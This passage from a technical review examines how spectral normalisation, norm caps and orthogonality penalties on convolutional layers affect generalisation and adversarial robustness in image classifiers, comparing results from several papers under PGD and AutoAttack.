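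The method was designed for generative adversarial networks, not as a defence. In these networks, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training is often unstable, and limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant makes it steadier. During training on CIFAR-10, the norms of the discriminator's seven convolutional layers, as the paper measures them, mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05, with larger deviations in two layers at the beginning. Training with the method took about 10 to 20% longer than with weight normalisation on CIFAR-10, and hardly longer than with no normalisation on STL-10, a dataset of larger images.

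Miyato and colleagues argue that an orthogonality penalty does harm by raising small singular values. In the example it would raise the 0.1 to 1, although training may have made that value small because the direction holds no useful information. To test this, they widened the discriminator's last layers, which gave it more directions than it needed. Image quality fell with the orthogonality penalty but not with spectral normalisation. At the standard width the two methods had similar inception scores, a measure of image quality for which higher is better. On CIFAR-10 spectral normalisation scored 7.42 and the penalty scored 7.40. On STL-10 the penalty scored higher, at 8.56 against 8.28.

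For a certified classifier, small singular values have a drawback that this experiment does not measure. If each layer multiplies a direction by 0.033, the signal along it nearly vanishes after two layers, as does any gradient passing back along it. The margin then has to come from the few remaining directions.

### Projecting back to a cap

Gouk and colleagues leave a layer alone until its norm exceeds a chosen cap λ. After each ordinary update, they replace the weight matrix by

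W / max(1, ‖W‖ / λ).

With a cap of 4, the example matrix does not change. With a cap of 2, its singular values become 2, 0.67 and 0.067, because the projection scales the whole matrix. Gouk and colleagues describe the result as the closest matrix that satisfies the cap, with distance measured in the same norm. In the spectral norm, other matrices are equally close. Lowering only the 3 to 2 would also move the matrix by 1, and would preserve more of the layer. Miyato and colleagues rejected this kind of clipping because computing all the singular values takes too much computation.

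The norm in the formula can be the 1-norm, the 2-norm (the spectral norm) or the ∞-norm. The 1-norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of the matrix, and the ∞-norm is the largest such sum in any row. Neither depends only on the singular values, but the projection still multiplies every singular value by the same factor. One pass over the weights is enough to compute either norm exactly, so Gouk and colleagues recommend them to anyone who needs a guarantee. For the 2-norm they use power iteration, which takes about as much computation as one extra forward and backward pass on a single image. An earlier version of the paper puts the increase in running time at a few per cent. When they ran power iteration to convergence after training, they found that some layers of a network were slightly above its cap.

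The projection also covers batch normalisation, which the Parseval method left out. The Lipschitz constant of a batch normalisation layer is the largest factor, in absolute value, by which it multiplies any channel. Gouk and colleagues cap this factor in the same way, using a running average of the variance because single-batch estimates are noisy.

Capping the spectral norm of each of d layers at λ bounds the Lipschitz constant of a plain chain of layers by λ^d. The network whose layers exceeded the cap had 19 layers and λ = 4, so even if every layer had met the cap, the bound would have been 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, before counting batch normalisation. Such a cap can still act as a regulariser, but the bound is far too large to certify robustness.

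### Other measures of orthogonality

Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, compared four penalties on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue of WᵀW − I equals σ² − 1, where σ is a singular value of W, so the eigenvalues in the example are 8, 0 and −0.99.

Soft orthogonality uses the same penalty as Parseval regularisation, λ‖WᵀW − I‖². For a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1, the penalty is λ(64 + 0 + 0.98), or about 65λ. The gradient pushes the 3 down about 240 times as hard as it pushes the 0.1 up, so a large singular value shrinks towards 1 long before a small one grows to 1.

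The penalty that did best in the paper uses the spectral norm in place of the sum of squares:

λ · σ(WᵀW − I).

Bansal and colleagues call it spectral restricted isometry property (SRIP) regularisation, after a condition from signal processing that limits how much a matrix can change the length of a vector. The penalty depends only on the singular value whose square is furthest from 1. In the example, the penalty starts at 8λ and acts only on the 3 until that singular value has fallen to about 1.41, where its square is as far above 1 as 0.1² is below 1. The penalty then begins to raise the 0.1 as well. For a square matrix, both penalties bring all three singular values to 1 if nothing opposes them. SRIP estimates its norm with two rounds of power iteration on WᵀW − I, and the running time per batch hardly changes.

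The mutual coherence penalty uses the largest entry of WᵀW − I to approximate the strongest correlation between two columns of W. The double soft version adds ‖WWᵀ − I‖² to the soft orthogonality penalty to cover both wide and tall matrices.

Another penalty from 2018 targets the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. This ratio is 30 in the example, and its minimum is 1. An orthogonal matrix reaches that minimum, but so does a matrix with singular values 3, 3 and 3. A condition-number penalty alone therefore evens out the singular values but does not bound the Lipschitz constant.

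The table shows each method's effect on the example without the classification loss. The penalties approach their results over many updates, whereas normalisation and the cap take effect immediately.

| Method | Acts on | Singular values 3, 1, 0.1 become |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, when the largest reaches 1 | All, by the same factor | 1, 0.33, 0.033 |
| Spectral norm penalty, when the largest reaches 1 | The largest | 1, 1, 0.1 |
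| Spectral normalisation | All, by the same factor | 1, 0.33, 0.033 |
| Cap of 2 | All, by the same factor, if the norm exceeds 2 | 2, 0.67, 0.067 |
| Soft orthogonality | Each value that differs from 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| SRIP | The value whose square is furthest from 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

### The norm of a convolution

To apply their methods to a convolutional layer, Yoshida and Miyato, Miyato and colleagues, and Bansal and colleagues reshape the kernel, the layer's set of filters, into a small matrix. Each filter becomes a row, or a column in Bansal and colleagues' version. But the layer applies its filters at every position in the image, and the matrix for the whole operation is much larger and generally has a different norm.

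The spectral norm of a convolution's reshaped filter can differ from the norm of the layer, as a filter with two weights, 0.707 and 0.707, shows. Reshaped into a matrix, the filter is a single row of Euclidean length 1, so its spectral norm is 1. As a convolution, it replaces each value of a signal with 0.707 times the sum of that value and the next. It therefore turns a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 into zero and makes a constant signal 1.414 times as large, which is the true norm of the layer.

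The reshaped kernel consists of the rows of the large matrix that belong to one position. Part of a matrix cannot have a larger norm than the whole, so the reshaped norm is at most the true norm and is often smaller. Gouk and colleagues call it a loose upper bound in the later version of their paper, but the two-weight filter is a counterexample. By the copying argument from Parseval networks, the true norm for a 3 × 3 filter is at most three times the reshaped norm. Ten such layers with reshaped norm 1 could therefore have a product bound of up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

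Gouk and colleagues avoid the problem without building the large matrix. They run power iteration with the convolution in place of W and the transposed convolution in place of Wᵀ. Deep learning software already uses the transposed convolution to pass gradients back. The iteration accounts for the layer's padding and stride and converges to the true norm. For the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, they sum the absolute values of the filter weights, which gives the exact value, 1.414, in the two-weight example.

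### One small matrix per frequency

The Fourier transform, which expresses a signal as a sum of waves, gives all the singular values of a circular convolution at once. In a circular convolution, a filter that runs off one edge of the image re-enters at the opposite edge. The convolution can change a wave's height and shift it, but cannot change its frequency, so the singular values can be computed separately for each frequency.

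A circular signal of four values has four frequencies. The two-weight filter multiplies the constant wave by 1.414, the two waves that repeat every four values by 1, and the alternating wave by 0. These factors, 1.414, 1, 1 and 0, are the singular values of the convolution's 4 × 4 matrix.

A layer with several channels also mixes them, so each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single factor. The matrix has one row per output channel and one column per input channel, and its entries are the Fourier transforms of the filters at that frequency. The layer's singular values are those of all these matrices combined, and the largest is its spectral norm. Gouk and colleagues credit Sedghi, Gupta and Long with proposing this use of Fourier analysis in 2018.

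On a 32 × 32 image, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns, which the Fourier transform replaces with 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64. The computation needed to find all the singular values grows with the cube of the matrix size, so this split reduces it by a factor of about a million. The decomposition still takes much more computation than a round of power iteration, and it is only approximate for the many networks that surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around.

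### From orthogonal kernels to orthogonal convolutions

An orthogonality penalty on the reshaped kernel can be zero even when the convolution's rows are not orthonormal. Let M be the small matrix at one frequency and M* its conjugate transpose. The convolution has orthonormal rows only if MM* is the identity at every frequency, but a reshaped kernel with orthonormal rows guarantees only that MM* equals the identity on average over the frequencies. In the two-weight example, the squared factors are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which average to 1. The penalty is therefore zero, although the layer enlarges one wave by 41% and removes another.

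Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that orthogonality of the kernel is necessary but not sufficient for orthogonality of the convolution, and proposed a penalty that closes the gap. It compares the filters with shifted copies of themselves and of one another. At zero shift, the inner product of a filter with itself should be 1, and every other inner product should be 0. Wang and colleagues compute all of them by convolving the kernel K with itself:

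λ · ‖Conv(K, K) − I₀‖²,

where I₀ has an identity matrix at zero shift and zeros everywhere else. For a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, this checks 25 relative positions, whereas the penalty on the reshaped kernel checks only one.

For the two-weight filter, the inner products at shifts of −1, 0 and 1 are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The penalty on the reshaped kernel uses only the 1 in the middle. The new penalty is λ(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5λ, and it falls to zero only if one weight is 0 and the other is 1 or −1. With a single channel, the only orthogonal filters of this length pass each value on unchanged or with its sign reversed, possibly moved by one place. More channels allow filters that do more than this, but orthogonality of the convolution is always a stricter condition than orthogonality of the reshaped kernel, unless the filter moves by its own width at each step. In that case its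 positions do not overlap and the two conditions are the same.

*Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) derives how the self-convolution corresponds to CCᵀ − I, where C is the large matrix of the layer. In the circular example with four positions, ‖CCᵀ − I‖² is 2, four times the self-convolution's value of 0.5. The self-convolution therefore penalises the large matrix without constructing it, and Wang and colleagues report little overhead. As with the Parseval penalty, the order of the product does not affect the gradient, so the same formula works for wide and tall matrices. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) still defines orthogonality through the large matrix.

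### Accuracy in the original papers

Most of this work aimed to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images. Yoshida and Miyato, Gouk and colleagues, and Bansal and colleagues did not test their networks against attacks. Wang and colleagues did, but most of their experiments concern accuracy and the quality of the learned features.

Yoshida and Miyato came closest to addressing robustness. They supposed that a network generalises badly if small changes to the test images affect it strongly, and they measured how steeply the loss changed with the input. As the gap between training and test accuracy grew during training, this slope rose at test images and fell at training images. This supports limiting the slope everywhere, as a spectral norm penalty does, and not just around the training data. However, the evidence is a correlation, and the slope of the loss at unaltered images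 is a poor guide to what an attacker could find nearby.

Their penalty helped most with very large batches, which usually harm generalisation. With batches of 4,096 images, it gave the best test accuracy in all four of their settings. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones) reached 69.7% with their penalty, 67.1% with weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did better on the same network, by 71.8% to 70.9%.

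Gouk and colleagues compared their caps with this penalty on several datasets. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. SINS-10 consists of ten-class subsets of ImageNet with 9,000 training images each. VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutions, and WRN stands for wide ResNet.

| Dataset and network | No regulariser | Spectral norm penalty | Cap, 1-norm | Cap, 2-norm | Cap, ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
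| CIFAR-10, VGG | 90.43 | 90.14 | 92.48 | 92.57 | 91.64 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 95.13 | 95.21 | 95.34 | 95.32 | 95.82 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 65.46 | 65.32 | 69.59 | 68.25 | 69.16 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | 77.94 | 77.93 | 78.16 | 79.00 | 79.39 |
| SVHN, VGG | 96.90 | 96.88 | 97.17 | 96.94 | 97.35 |
| SVHN, WRN | 97.97 | 98.02 | 98.00 | 97.93 | 98.03 |
| SINS-10, VGG | 63.73 | 63.81 | 71.24 | 69.96 | 70.92 |
| SINS-10, WRN | 68.26 | 76.85 | 72.85 | 75.89 | 74.09 |

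No norm was best across all networks and datasets. The caps improved the VGG networks by one to four points on the CIFAR datasets and by six or more on SINS-10. Wide ResNets gained little except on SINS-10, where the older penalty beat all three caps.

The gains were largest when there were few training images. Gouk and colleagues trained VGG networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, and with 5,000 images the capped networks were about ten percentage points more accurate than those with the weaker regularisers. The gap narrowed as they added images. In wide ResNets, the spectral norm penalty did very well on small subsets but lost its advantage as the training set grew. A limit on the Lipschitz constant rules out functions that change abruptly, and this helps less when there are enough images to rule them out anyway.

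Choosing the cap was difficult. Gouk and colleagues used separate caps for convolutional, fully connected and batch normalisation layers. After an automatic search found good values for a VGG network on CIFAR-100, they multiplied all three by a common factor and retrained. Caps slightly below the best values greatly reduced accuracy, and at 0.6 times the best values the network with 1-norm caps failed to train. Above the best values, accuracy declined slowly towards that of an unregularised network. The search found very different values for each dataset, architecture and norm, and the researchers concluded that there is no typical range to start from. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the settings as intuitive to tune, and the direction of the effect is easy to predict.

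Results for the older spectral norm penalty depended just as much on the settings. A wide ResNet with this penalty failed to train on SVHN in the earlier version of the paper, scoring 9.09%, but scored 98.02% in the later version.

Bansal and colleagues reported lower error rates with SRIP on every dataset they tried. For a wide ResNet, the error fell from 4.16% to 3.60% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.50% to 18.19% on CIFAR-100. They found SRIP slightly better than the spectral norm penalty, which had an error of 19.08% on CIFAR-100. However, they ran that penalty with λ = 0.1, which they described as Yoshida and Miyato's default, although Yoshida and Miyato had used 0.01.

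Since ‖WᵀW − I‖² and ‖WWᵀ − I‖² have the same gradient, the double soft penalty, which adds the two, is equivalent to the simple one at twice the strength. Bansal and colleagues also tried a selective version, which uses whichever product suits the shape of the matrix and is therefore equivalent to the simple penalty. They report that the double penalty always beat the selective one, yet in their table the simple penalty beats the double one in five of six cases, once by 2.2 points. Because the simple and selective penalties have the same gradient, some of these gaps must come from other training settings or from chance. Improvements of a few tenths of a point over the baseline may have the same causes.

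Bansal and colleagues started the penalty with λ between 0.1 and 0.2, lowered it in stages from the 20th pass through the data, and switched it off after the 120th. Leaving out this schedule raised the wide ResNet's error with SRIP by 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100, because orthogonality helped early in training but hindered it later. This result is awkward for a defence, since attackers face the Lipschitz constant of the finished network, and nothing held the singular values near 1 during the last 80 passes.

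Penalising the convolution instead of the reshaped kernel raised accuracy further. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues report 75.3% for an ordinary 18-layer ResNet, 76.5% with the kernel penalty and 78.1% with their convolution penalty. For a 34-layer ResNet, the figures were 76.7%, 77.5% and 78.7%.

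## Weight regularisers compared under stronger attacks and different settings

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tested norm and orthogonality penalties against stronger attacks than the one-step attack in the Parseval paper. The penalties often helped against very small perturbations. But at 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a strong attack brought accuracy close to zero with or without the penalties, unless the network was also adversarially trained.

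### Norm penalties under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang's *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argued that small layer norms may be neither necessary nor effective for robustness. They first derived exact formulas for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm of a convolution that account for stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The stride affects the 1-norm. For example, if a single 3 × 3 filter has nine weights that are all 1, then at a stride of one, a pixel in the middle of the image is multiplied by all nine weights, so the 1-norm is 9. At a stride of two, each pixel is multiplied by at most four weights, so the 1-norm is 4. According to Liang and Huang, the earlier formulas of Gouk and colleagues ignore stride and padding.

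For a 5 × 5 kernel with 512 input and 256 output channels, computing the ∞-norm by formula took about 0.2 milliseconds, while finding the spectral norm by power iteration took 2.6 seconds. Liang and Huang treat the norms as interchangeable because each bounds the others up to a constant, but for a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns, that constant allows the spectral norm to be anywhere from 1/256 of the 1-norm to 256 times as large. Using the 1-norm and ∞-norm together bounds the spectral norm more tightly, since it is at most the square root of their product.

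Their own regulariser, norm decay, adds the average 1-norm or ∞-norm of the layers to the loss. They compared it with weight decay and singular value clipping, which reduces any singular value above a cap to that cap. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10, with four strengths of each regulariser, and tested them with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that needs no manual tuning. At ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, all regularised networks had practically zero accuracy, so they used 1/255 for the comparison.

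The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. The first figure in each pair is for the regulariser's strongest setting, and the second is for the best of the four settings.

| Network | No regulariser | Weight decay | Singular value clipping | 1-norm decay | ∞-norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 / 60.6 | 48.8 / 56.7 | 56.5 / 62.5 | 56.9 / 60.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 / 40.9 | 35.2 / 43.2 | 24.5 / 38.3 | 20.0 / 38.9 |
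| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 / 37.0 | 30.5 / 37.4 | 33.6 / 38.2 | 28.6 / 37.6 |
| RegNetX | 34.8 | 23.7 / 31.0 | 27.7 / 29.0 | 29.2 / 34.3 | 23.2 / 30.6 |

The strongest setting reduced robust accuracy in all 16 cases. The best of the four settings raised it in 11, but most of the gains were small, and choosing the setting by its test result favours the regulariser. The largest gain was on ResNet-18, where clipping at 1.5 raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points and clean accuracy by one point. Liang and Huang conclude that regularising norms can slightly hurt robustness. That is clearly true of strong regularisation, but the results for moderate regularisation are mixed.

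Batch normalisation may also have undermined the experiment. The regularisers act on weights, but the standard ResNet, SENet and RegNet designs follow their convolutions with batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of those weights. If the networks kept batch normalisation, shrinking the norm of a convolution did not shrink the network's Lipschitz constant, and the results have little bearing on networks whose constant is small.

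Liang and Huang also trained the four architectures with three kinds of adversarial training. The resulting networks were far more robust than ordinary ones, but the ∞-norms of their layers were about as large or larger. Liang and Huang give two reasons why large norms need not make a network vulnerable. First, the network's Lipschitz constant can be small even when its layer norms are large. For example, ReLU(−c · ReLU(c · x)) is zero for every x, however large c is. Second, a network with a large Lipschitz constant can still be robust if its function is steep only where there are no images. They prove that if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a network can have perfect robust accuracy at budget ε and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

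So robustness does not require a small Lipschitz constant, but the certificate still does, along with a large enough margin. The paper also warns that a global bound reduces accuracy, since no 1-Lipschitz function fits 1/x well between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4. But a classifier does not have to match particular values, so dividing all its scores by 4 lowers the maximum slope from 4 to 1 without changing any prediction.

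Its case against earlier defences is weaker. Liang and Huang did not train Parseval networks, because the Parseval penalty acts on the reshaped kernel and may not control the true norm. They relied instead on the results table in the 2017 paper, which they read as showing slight gains in most cases and losses in some. That reading is fair for SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 the full method gained almost 11 points at one attack strength. They also attacked the best orthogonal network of Li and colleagues at 8/255 and measured 8.4% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for the best defences of the time. Perturbations within this budget can have an ℓ2 length about 12 times 36/255, the radius for which Li and colleagues reported certificates.

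### Why an attack can fail on a vulnerable network

A regulariser can raise accuracy under attack without removing any adversarial examples, by making them harder for the attack to find. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three ways this happens, even in networks trained without any defence.

The first is a loss close to zero. Gradient attacks follow the slope of the classification loss, which, with two classes and a large margin m, is roughly proportional to e^(−m). In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the average margin was 7.2 for images where a one-step attack succeeded and 18.7 where it failed, giving factors of about 0.0007 and 0.000000007. The one-step attack uses only the sign of each slope, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But at margins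 above about 17, single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, and the computed gradient becomes unreliable.

The small network showed a sign of this. Its accuracy was higher on perturbations computed from its own gradients (14.04%) than on perturbations computed from another network's (13.22%), even though an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. To correct the attack, Lee and Chandrakasan treat the second most likely class as the target, which makes the loss large again, and move the image towards that class.

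An attack can also fail because of the kinks in ReLU and max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small window. The gradient is computed through the units that are active at the original image, but a perturbation can activate others. In the small network, a one-step attack at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and 20.6% of the max-pooling choices. The corrected attack replaces both functions with smooth ones to compute gradients, but still tests the perturbed image on the unmodified network.

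Finally, some training methods only slow the attack down. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a 28-layer wide ResNet with weight decay that grew tenfold every 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Under PGD with five steps and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for an unregularised network. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%. When an attacker cannot run that many steps, Lee and Chandrakasan suggest starting PGD in a direction in which the slope changes quickly, which one round of power iteration can estimate.

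They then compared regularisers on the wide ResNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The orthonormality penalty is the Parseval penalty without the weighted averages. The input gradient penalty penalises the slope of the loss at the training images instead of the weights. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, before and after the attack was corrected.

| Regulariser | Clean | One-step attack | One-step, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
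|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.65 | 21.90 | 5.94 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 93.64 | 31.47 | 20.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Growing weight decay | 91.52 | 47.83 | 36.46 | 1.85 | 0.63 |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34 | 31.50 | 9.86 | 7.50 | 2.25 |
| Orthonormality penalty | 93.47 | 27.19 | 13.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Input gradient penalty | 89.75 | 24.93 | 23.18 | 12.80 | 12.79 |
| Adversarial training | 82.67 | 67.62 | 66.46 | 65.58 | 64.82 |

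The orthonormality penalty improves accuracy by about five points under the one-step attack, but not under PGD. Correcting the attack removes about two-thirds of the accuracy obtained with spectral normalisation in each test, but some of its benefit remains. At half the budget, 2/255, the spectrally normalised network kept 23.5% accuracy under corrected PGD, compared with 1.2% for the unregularised network.

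A faulty attack can also make a penalty look worse than it is. Under uncorrected PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the unregularised network had 21.47% accuracy, compared with 0.07% for weight decay and 0.15% for the orthonormality penalty. The unregularised network only appeared more robust because its large weights produced large margins and misleading gradients. Under the corrected attack, all three networks had at most 0.02% accuracy.

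The corrected attack can still overestimate robust accuracy. For one network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the true robust accuracy was 52.40%, as computed by an exact method. Ordinary PGD gave 54.96%, and the corrected version gave 54.09%.

### Shifting scale between layers

Because ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z) for any c above 0, multiplying a layer's weights and bias by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, if two layers have single weights of 8 and 0.5, weight decay penalises the sum of their squares, which is 64.25. Rescaling with c = 1/4 makes both weights 2 and reduces the sum to 8, but the product of the weights, which gives the Lipschitz bound, is still 4.

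Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks via Weight Scale Shifting Invariant Regularizations*, worked out what this means for deep networks. Among all the ways to spread the scale over K layers, weight decay is smallest when every layer has the same norm. If P is the product of the norms, this minimum is

K · P^(2/K).

Doubling the product P raises the minimum penalty by only 15% in a ten-layer network and 5% in a 28-layer one, so weight decay constrains P only very weakly in deep networks. Liu and colleagues call it ineffective for this reason, which goes a little too far because the minimum still increases with P. The spectral norm penalty has the same weakness, but an orthogonality penalty avoids it by pulling each layer towards a fixed scale.

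Their alternative penalises the squared product of the norms directly, and adds a second term that encourages each layer to have many weights near zero. The norm they use is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, not the spectral norm. For a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix, this norm is about 22.6 while the spectral norm is 1, so the product over many layers becomes extremely large. To compensate, the penalty needs a small coefficient, which was 10⁻⁶ for small networks on MNIST, 10⁻²⁴ for a wide ResNet and 10⁻³¹ for a VGG network.

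The MNIST experiments compared the new penalty only with weight decay. Under ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.03, the new penalty raised accuracy from 87.68% to 90.09% in a fully connected network and from 92.22% to 93.85% in a convolutional one. These are averages over five runs, and the gains are larger than the spread between runs. With adversarial training, the gain in the convolutional network shrank to 0.07 percentage points.

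The CIFAR-10 comparison includes Parseval training. The table gives accuracies in per cent under ten-step PGD. The last column is for networks that were also adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 0.01.

| Network | Regulariser | Clean | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.03, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Weight decay | 90.72 | 27.67 | 13.13 | 27.67 |
| | Parseval, orthogonality only | 88.72 | 34.63 | 1.46 | 26.72 |
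| | Product penalty | 91.06 | 28.57 | 16.23 | 28.89 |
| Wide ResNet | Weight decay | 92.22 | 21.25 | 2.03 | 41.01 |
| | Parseval, orthogonality only | 92.86 | 12.78 | 0.55 | 36.84 |
| | Full Parseval | 91.33 | 27.90 | 1.01 | 29.43 |
| | Product penalty | 92.45 | 16.71 | 3.03 | 44.15 |
| | Product penalty, weighted averages | 89.06 | 30.87 | 12.40 | 45.39 |

Parseval training again helped only against small perturbations, and not in every case. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the full method beat weight decay on the wide ResNet, but orthogonality alone did much worse than weight decay, although it had done better on the VGG network. Adding the full method to adversarial training lowered accuracy by almost 12 points at 0.03, similar to the drop on CIFAR-100 in the original paper.

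The figures for the product penalty are probably too high. A budget of 0.03 is nearly 8/255, and Liang and Huang found almost no accuracy left at half that budget, in networks that included a VGG. The difference may well come from the attack, which took only ten steps and had none of the corrections described above. In a related experiment with another loss function, a wide ResNet with weight decay and no adversarial training kept 63.02% accuracy at 0.01 and 60.51% at 0.03. Accuracy fell by only 2.5 points when the budget tripled, so the attack is probably failing. The comparison also favours the new method because Liu and colleagues tuned its strength for each network but kept weight decay and the Parseval penalty at 0.0001 throughout.

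### Orthogonal weights or low-rank weights

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every input vector, but another line of work recommends low-rank matrices, which discard most directions. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, observed that adversarial training made some weight matrices sparser and lower in rank. They then tried to make networks robust by encouraging both properties directly.

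Langenberg and colleagues measure effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For a 3 × 3 matrix, it ranges from 1, when only one singular value is non-zero, to √3, or about 1.73, when all three are equal. Orthogonal matrices therefore have the highest effective rank. For the matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1 from the previous section, it is 1.30. To reduce the rank, they penalise the sum of the singular values, which lowers all of them at the same rate until they reach zero. By the time the 3 has fallen to 2, the other two are zero. An orthogonality penalty would instead raise the 0.1 to 1.

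A linear classifier with two inputs shows why low rank might help. Suppose its weights are (1, 1) and the second input is always 0 in real data. An attacker who can change each input by ε can shift the score by 2ε. Setting the second weight to 0 leaves every prediction on real data unchanged and halves the shift to ε. Langenberg and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for linear classifiers whose data lie in a subspace, provided that removing the unused directions does not make the weights less sparse.

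The experiments used a small fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Attacks with a budget of 0.05 changed almost all of the ordinary networks' correct predictions. The regularisers reduced this share substantially, but less than adversarial training did. On Fashion-MNIST, a stronger rank penalty gave more robustness, but the strongest setting reduced clean accuracy from 90.4% to 84.0%.

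Both recommendations would reduce the largest singular value from 3, but they disagree about the small ones. Settling the question would require varying only the smaller singular values while holding the spectral norm fixed, which none of these studies did. The closest evidence comes from the small network of Lee and Chandrakasan, which had no batch normalisation. Under corrected PGD at 4/255, it had 1.6% accuracy without a regulariser, 5.2% with the orthonormality penalty and 13.2% with spectral normalisation, which controls only the largest singular value. This suggests that the largest value matters most. But spectral normalisation fixes a layer's scale exactly, whereas the penalty was weak and may have left some norms well above 1.

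Liu and colleagues' results give some support for sparsity. When they used each half of their regulariser alone on a wide ResNet, the product term helped against the one-step attack and the sparsity term helped against PGD. The two recommendations may also apply to different directions. An orthogonal layer protects the margin by preserving the directions in which images of different classes differ, which a classifier needs. Directions in which the data hardly vary are useful mainly to an attacker.

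### Absum and attacks made of a single wave

Some attacks exploit the convolution itself. The singular vectors of a circular convolution are waves, so an attacker can fool many convolutional networks by adding one well-chosen wave to every image, without knowing the weights. In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) proposed a defence that takes little computation and penalises the absolute value of the sum of each filter's weights. They start from the ∞-norm, which is computed for the worst combination of positive and negative inputs. After a ReLU no input is negative, so they consider an input of all ones instead.

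Absum does not bound the Lipschitz constant. A filter with weights 0.707 and −0.707 sums to zero, so Absum does not penalise it, but it makes an alternating signal 1.414 times as large. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, but a perturbation of them can still alternate in sign because it can lower some activations and raise others.

Absum still worked against the attack it was designed for. With waves of size 10/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy at the most damaging frequency was 11.4% with weight decay, 53.9% with Absum and 74.0% with a cap on the true spectral norm of the convolutions. Absum ran about ten times faster than the cap and had slightly higher clean accuracy (89.7% vs. 88.4%).

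Both methods also helped on CIFAR-10 against PGD perturbations made for another copy of the network. At 4/255, accuracy rose from 15.9% without a regulariser to 26.3% with Absum and 48.9% with the cap. On SVHN, every regulariser lowered accuracy from the unregularised network's 54.4%. Kanai and colleagues state that Absum does not help against ordinary PGD unless the network is also trained adversarially. With adversarial training, Absum raised accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by about six points on MNIST at 0.3.

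### The norm near the data

The strongest reply in favour of norm control is that these penalties control the wrong norm. Around a given image x, a ReLU network is linear for small enough perturbations δ:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x) · δ,

where J(x), the Jacobian, contains the slope of every score with respect to every pixel value. It is the product of the weight matrices after deleting the units that are switched off at x. Its spectral norm is therefore at most the product of the layers' norms, and may be far smaller.

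If adversarial training penalises the distance between a network's scores on the clean and attacked images, then within the linear region it amounts to a spectral norm penalty on the Jacobian J(x) at each training image x. This is because the worst perturbation of length ε in that region moves the scores by ε times the spectral norm of J(x). The search for this perturbation multiplies by J(x) and its transpose in turn, as power iteration does. Roth and colleagues proved the equivalence and call the penalty data-dependent operator norm regularisation.

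This fits the finding that adversarially trained networks have large layer norms. Layers can be steep as long as their steep directions do not line up around the data. Liang and Huang similarly conclude that the local Lipschitz constant is what matters. Lee and Chandrakasan's comparison is consistent with this. The input gradient penalty, which acts on slopes at the training images, kept 12.79% accuracy under corrected PGD, while no method that acts on the weights kept more than 2.25%.

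But a small slope at the image is not enough, as the gap between 12.79% and adversarial training's 64.82% shows. The linear description no longer holds once the perturbation switches a ReLU, and a one-step attack at 8/255 switches thousands. Adversarial training searches the whole region within the budget, but only approximately and only around the training images. A certificate requires a bound that holds throughout that region for new images too. A global Lipschitz bound provides this with a single number, but it also limits the slope where there are no images.

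### Sensitivity to settings

The table summarises how the five studies chose their settings and what they found when the settings changed.

| Study | Penalty strength | Batch normalisation | Architecture and dataset | Tuned per dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Huang | The strongest setting always lowered robust accuracy; moderate ones varied | Not varied | Moderate settings helped ResNet-18 and SENet-18 but not RegNetX | CIFAR-10 only; results for all strengths |
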